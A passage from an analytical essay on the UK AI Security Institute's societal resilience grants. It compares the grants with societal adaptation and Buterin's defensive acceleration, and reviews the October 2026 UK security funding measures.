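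Willis and colleagues had three small commercial language models write strategies for simple games. Half of the prompts called for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. In one of the games, every player has one unit to keep or contribute, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players:

payoff = 2 × contributors ÷ group size, plus 1 for a player who keeps their unit

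Each player gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of four, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back only 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 from it, so each player does better by keeping the unit, whatever the others do.

The researchers then simulated 2,000 rounds in which 512 users tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. They scored the outcome from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. The score for this game was 65% when agents played in groups of four and 4% in groups of 64. In a game about harvesting a shared resource such as a forest, the score fell from 91% to 15%. Larger groups also drove out the cooperative strategies. In the contribution game with groups of 64, about 65% of users ended up with a selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini.

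The drop from 65% to 4% reflects the rules of the contribution game as well as the behaviour of language models. The multiplier stays at 2 however large the group is, so a contributor in a group of 64 gets back only 2 ÷ 64 = 0.03 of its unit. The net loss from contributing rises from 0.5 to 0.97, which would give even a well-designed agent a much stronger incentive to keep its unit. A version that kept this loss constant as the group grew would help to separate the effect of the rules from that of the models' behaviour.

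The agents also could not communicate or recognise one another. Willis and colleagues chose this setting to resemble strangers' assistants competing for the same online service, and they suggest that reputations or communication channels might restore cooperation. An agent can only have a reputation if others can identify it, so this finding gives some support to the agent identifiers on AISI's list of topics.

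### Breadth and the missing second phase

One objection to the programme is that it spread its money too thinly. A grant of £200,000 might pay for two or three researchers for a year, and the 20 projects covered subjects ranging from courtrooms to telephone networks. Their results are also hard to compare. They include a percentage of photographs located, a count of crises and a score in a game, so AISI has no common measure for deciding which problem deserves more money. The Southampton and King's papers describe problems without testing remedies, although AISI had invited applicants to "propose and test interventions".

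AISI had called the scope "deliberately broad". Its stated aims for the first phase were to gather ideas about unfamiliar risks, build a community of researchers and find promising directions for larger grants. This is a reasonable way to explore a new field. When nobody knows which problems matter most, 20 small projects are more likely to turn up something important than two large ones, and each failure costs little. But much of the benefit depends on somebody giving the best ideas more money.

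There is no sign that AISI did so through this programme. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a second phase or said publicly what happened to the remaining £4.5 million. Cummings wrote in March 2026 that larger awards were still planned, but this is weak evidence of AISI's intentions because Cummings presented year-old grants as news in the same article.

AISI did open other funds, including the £5 million Challenge Fund, launched on 5 March 2025. According to the UK government, it offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI security, including how to protect critical systems from failure. The fund overlaps with the systemic grants, but it can hardly be the promised second phase, because AISI had said that the results of the first phase would guide the second, and in early March the first projects had barely begun, if at all.

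Alignment research, which concerns the models themselves, received much more money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, had grown to £27 million and made 60 awards in its first round. Some of that money is from companies and charities rather than public funds, but the total is almost seven times the £4 million set aside for the first systemic grants. AISI may have used the findings of the 20 systemic projects in its own research or in advice to ministers. Without larger grants to follow up the best of them, though, the breadth of the first systemic round is harder to justify.

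## Resilience policy and the case for calling it defensive acceleration

The AI Security Institute set up its grants programme to increase societal resilience, meaning the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Two proposals from outside government illustrate what this might involve: societal adaptation, which aims to reduce the damage AI does once people have access to it, and defensive acceleration, which aims to build protective technology faster than technology that helps attackers.

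### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five steps. A company develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most policy for advanced AI acts on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests. Adaptation accepts that the model exists and is available, and acts on the other three. The climate equivalent is preparing for a warmer world rather than cutting emissions. AISI cites the paper in the post that launched the grants.

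The paper's running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive emails tailored to particular people. In the example, a criminal uses an AI model to write such emails to staff at an arms manufacturer, steals secret documents and sells them to a hostile state.

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive to attempt. The company could keep its employees' names and contact details private, and the government could make punishment more likely.
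- Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. The company could train staff to spot suspicious emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy limits the damage after a theft. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, and the government could discourage staff from working for the hostile state, which may need their unwritten know-how to use the real ones.

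The three kinds of measure act on different parts of the same product:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If criminals make 100 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each theft does £1 million of damage, the expected loss is £2 million a year. Halving one factor cuts the loss to £1 million, and halving all three cuts it to £250,000, so several mediocre measures can achieve a lot together. But the factors affect one another. For example, a criminal whose emails succeed less often can have the model write twice as many at almost no extra cost.

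Bernardi and colleagues give two main reasons for not relying only on restrictions on AI models. The first is that capable models get cheaper to train, so rules for developers would have to cover more and more small developers. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The second is that restrictions also block good uses. For example, removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

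They define resilience more narrowly than AISI's usage suggests, as a society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out, and measuring whether they work. They offer their examples only as illustrations and do not claim that any particular measure is effective.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to "effective accelerationists", who want technology in general to advance faster. Buterin shares much of their enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He wants people to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack. Oxford researchers had already developed this idea as "differential technology development".

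He divides defence into four areas. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, and biological defence includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics and fast vaccines. The other two, cyber defence and information defence, differ in how easily people agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone agrees that someone who empties a stranger's bank account is an attacker, but people often disagree about who is spreading misinformation.

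The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. Buterin's example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and so helped it survive with weak central government. He argues that where attack is easy, people turn to a powerful protector, who may then become the threat. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), he says that a central authority, the World Health Organization, made the risk from Covid worse by being slow to accept that it was airborne. He wants protection that works without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

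### Testing the grants against the idea

Calling the grants defensive acceleration is an interpretation that nobody appears to have published. There are some indirect links between the two, but they don't show that the idea influenced the design of the grants. Bernardi and colleagues cite Buterin's 2023 essay in recommending that governments encourage defensive AI. The idea also had influential supporters in Britain. Moulange writes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped the government organise its 2023 AI Safety Summit, has arguably done more than anyone else to promote it there.

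The aims of the 20 projects are a better test. AISI has not published a breakdown by purpose, so the author sorted the projects for this table, based mainly on their titles.

| Main purpose | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protective tool | 5 | Confidential AI computing (Imperial); oversight of language models in clinics (Newton's Tree); AI agents for checking information (Oxford, McGill and Mila); an AI guide to investment strategies (Edinburgh); a model for hard choices (Oxford) |
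| Study a risk | 9 | Agents that operate computers (Oxford); disinformation in security incidents (Alan Turing Institute); agents in games (Edinburgh); cooperation among agents (King's); agents in telecoms (Leeds); AI in judicial decisions (Ulster); wearable devices (Glasgow and Edinburgh); synthetic data for driverless vehicles (Coventry); locating photographs (Southampton) |
| Train people or guide institutions | 6 | Public-sector AI (Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin); workforce skills (King's and partners); incident investigation (Nottingham); accountability (East Anglia and Sussex); workplace capabilities (Queen Mary); hazardous industries (Health and Safety Executive) |

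Four of these classifications are debatable. The investment guide may not protect anyone, and the model for hard choices is closer to decision theory than to a tool, so both could be left out. The plans for the Oxford project on computer-operating agents included a form of certification, and those for the Southampton project included ways to protect privacy, so both could be added. Depending on how those four are classified, between three and seven projects build something protective.

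So most of the programme was diagnosis, guidance or training. This counts against calling it defensive acceleration, because Buterin's proposal is about building things. Adaptation is a better fit, because assessing risks is the first step of the adaptation cycle. This work is also consistent with the exploratory aims AISI set for the first phase.

AISI's programme does not match Moulange's account of defensive acceleration, in which a funder should choose the areas that matter most, find technologies in them that probably favour defence, develop those ahead of the alternatives, and plan for defenders to adopt them. AISI chose breadth over priorities, and no follow-on grants have yet funded further work on the tools. The sums were also too small to accelerate much, since the five tool-building projects received at most £1 million between them.

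The central government funding is a weaker objection to calling the programme defensive acceleration than the small share of projects that built anything. *Defensive Accelerationism*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, presents Buterin's proposal as an alternative to giving governments control of AI to protect people. But funding research is different from controlling its results. The grants went to independent teams, and anyone can use a published method. Buterin also gives government research funding some of the credit for cheap solar panels.

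Overall, the programme fits societal adaptation well and defensive acceleration only in part.

### From safety to security

The institute's change of name in February 2025 made its interest in national security more explicit. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* pointed to the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. AI Now, a research group critical of the AI industry, took this as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI, and warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities of their own.

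Buterin does not use "defence" in this military sense. He was uneasy about enthusiasm for military technology because it seems to rest on the assumption that the country with the best weapons will reliably be in the right.

The UK AI Security Institute kept societal resilience on its agenda after changing its name. *Our Research Agenda* lists it among six areas of risk, alongside subjects such as cyber misuse and AI's influence on people. The agenda also includes work that is closer to defensive acceleration than most of the grants are. AISI's cyber researchers want to find tasks where AI helps defenders more than attackers, and to design "differential access" schemes that would give defenders an advantage. For instance, a company might let hospitals and software maintainers use a new model before the public can.

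AISI also set up a Societal Resilience team to monitor how people use frontier AI and advise the government on the risks. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team names four priorities:

- overreliance on AI in critical services such as energy grids
- emotional dependence on chatbots and AI companions
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets where many AI agents trade

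This list is much shorter than the one AISI gave grant applicants in 2024. The team chose risks it thought current or near-term AI could cause, that would do serious harm, and that researchers could feasibly track and reduce. It plans to test possible remedies. It also funds outside work on these risks through the Challenge Fund, so some of the interest behind the systemic grants continued under another name.

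### The measures of October 2026

In October 2026 the government put much more money into defensive technology. On 12 October it said that two pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Because these were potential vulnerabilities, some may have been flaws that no attacker could use. Officials planned to extend the pilots.

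The government also began planning for incidents in which AI agents cause damage faster than emergency services and officials can respond. It said it would consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, a subject close to the Nottingham project's.

The larger announcement came on 24 October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security measures, which add up to £415 million:

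| Measure | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A new AI Biosecurity Lab (£100 million), plus surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the wider economy |
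| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences, including a £25 million fund for British companies |

Excluding AISI's share, which is mainly for studying and testing AI systems, £295 million was for defences. That is about 74 times the money set aside for the first systemic grants.

These measures are much closer to defensive acceleration than the grants were. The Biosecurity Lab will start with early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments, both of which Buterin had recommended. Computer Weekly reported earlier in 2026 that the government wanted the Cyber Shield to find and repair software flaws at machine speed. The repair work is especially welcome, given the backlog of unfixed flaws. The vulnerability centre could add to that backlog if it finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

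They fit Buterin's preference for decentralisation less well. The lab will be an independent non-profit but will rely on up to £200 million of commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Much of this is credit for using the companies' models, so the lab's work could suffer if either company changed its terms. Balvi, a biodefence fund that Buterin praises in his 2023 essay, requires its projects to be open source. Some secrecy is reasonable in biosecurity, though, because published details can also help attackers.

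The ministers' reasoning also differed from Buterin's. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution (Narayan, 2026). Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833 with the expertise to enforce them. Narayan wanted the state to build similar expertise now, which would strengthen the central state.

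There is no evidence that the grants led to any of these measures. Narayan gave a more immediate reason for urgency, citing extraordinary predictions that AI companies and their employees had made in the preceding weeks. By then AI models had also become very good at finding software flaws, which would have given ministers a reason to act even without the grants programme.

### Why too few people pay for protection

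The benefits of resilience are often spread across many people, so each has little reason to pay for it. Suppose a study of AI-enabled fraud would cost £1 million, and its published findings would save each of 10,000 organisations £300. The total benefit is £3 million, so the study is worth doing. But no organisation would pay more than £300 for it, and each would rather let the others pay and read the findings for free. The players in the King's College contribution game faced the same problem.

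Economists call such goods public goods. Other features of resilience make the problem worse. Successful prevention, such as a blackout avoided, is hard to notice, and a politician who funds it today may leave office before it is needed. An AI developer also bears only part of the harm when a stranger misuses its model.

Buterin accepts that much of d/acc lacks a natural business model, and thinks decentralisation makes one harder to find. A company usually makes money by controlling access to something, and d/acc aims to have fewer points of control. He has helped to develop ways for large groups to fund public goods without a central planner. In one, quadratic funding, the number of people who support a project counts for more than the size of their donations. But he concedes that critics have found it turns into a popularity contest, in which visible applications do well and obscure software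 that everyone depends on gets nothing.

He also suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Owners would then benefit directly from security whose benefits are otherwise spread across society. A data centre at risk of a large claim would have a strong reason to improve its security, and its insurer would probably insist on it. But liability would also punish victims of hacking, some of whom, such as small hospitals, may lack the money and staff to protect themselves.

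Government funding is the more familiar answer, and AISI justifies its resilience work on the grounds that government can develop remedies that "may not otherwise happen". This argument supports some public spending but is not enough to determine how much. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, but nobody has worked out what the equivalent share for AI should be.

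### Whether resilience work succeeds

There is little evidence that such spending works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that efforts to build resilience to AI were uneven and largely untested.

The best evidence comes from other fields. Bernardi and colleagues point out that fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, which shows that a society can adapt to a dangerous technology without abolishing it. Their other main example, smoking, is less encouraging, because governments took decades to act after people widely understood the harm. AI models change within months, so a response that slow would be useless.

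Governments could test some measures now. A health service could give anti-phishing training to a randomly chosen half of its hospitals, send harmless fake phishing emails to all of them, and compare how many staff respond. It could also switch off an AI scheduling system for a day and see whether appointments go ahead. Such trials would be more informative than counting the vulnerabilities fixed, because they measure whether the protected service does better. Disasters that have never happened are much harder to test for, and an exercise can only cover failures that its organisers think of.

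The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, proposed in 2025, is meant to measure a country's resilience before a crisis. Its indicators cover how vulnerable the country is to AI risks, how well it could cope with harm, and how well it could adapt over time. For AI-enabled fraud, the indicators might include the share of people who bank online, how quickly banks can freeze a suspicious payment, and how long regulators take to change their rules. A developer could then consider where people will use a model, since the same model may do more harm in a country with slow banks and weak regulators.

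It is hard to know whether the indicators predict how much harm an incident will do. A country may have a detailed emergency plan that its officials have not read. Averages can also mislead. A country that scores 9, 9 and 1 out of 10 on the three measures has a higher average than one that scores 6 on each, but its weakness on the third measure may turn an incident into a disaster. Researchers could check the framework by scoring countries now and comparing the scores with the harm from later incidents. Until someone does that, the framework is more useful for finding gaps than for ranking countries.

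### Whether resilience excuses unsafe models

Some people worry that if resilience policy makes society responsible for coping with AI, companies might feel freer to release models they cannot control. Bernardi and colleagues reply that adaptation should complement restrictions on models, not replace them. Adaptation adds protection that still works when someone steals a model or removes its safeguards.

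The reply is right but incomplete, because the extra layer only helps if the others stay in place. Suppose a model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse, and society's defences stop half of the rest, so that only 5% of attempts do harm. If the company relaxes its safeguards because society is better protected, and they now stop only 80%, then 10% of attempts do harm, the same share as before the public paid for any defences.

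Resilience funding therefore needs to come with continued pressure on developers. The British government applied some in October 2026, when Narayan asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Ministers also said they would legislate where necessary.

Resilience may also come too late. In 2025, Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that AI far more capable than people may be only a few years away, which may not leave enough time to build good defences. In that case, governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. He proposed legal liability as the main tool. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use each week. Buterin is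 wary of central control, and he offered this highly centralised proposal only to give defences time to catch up.
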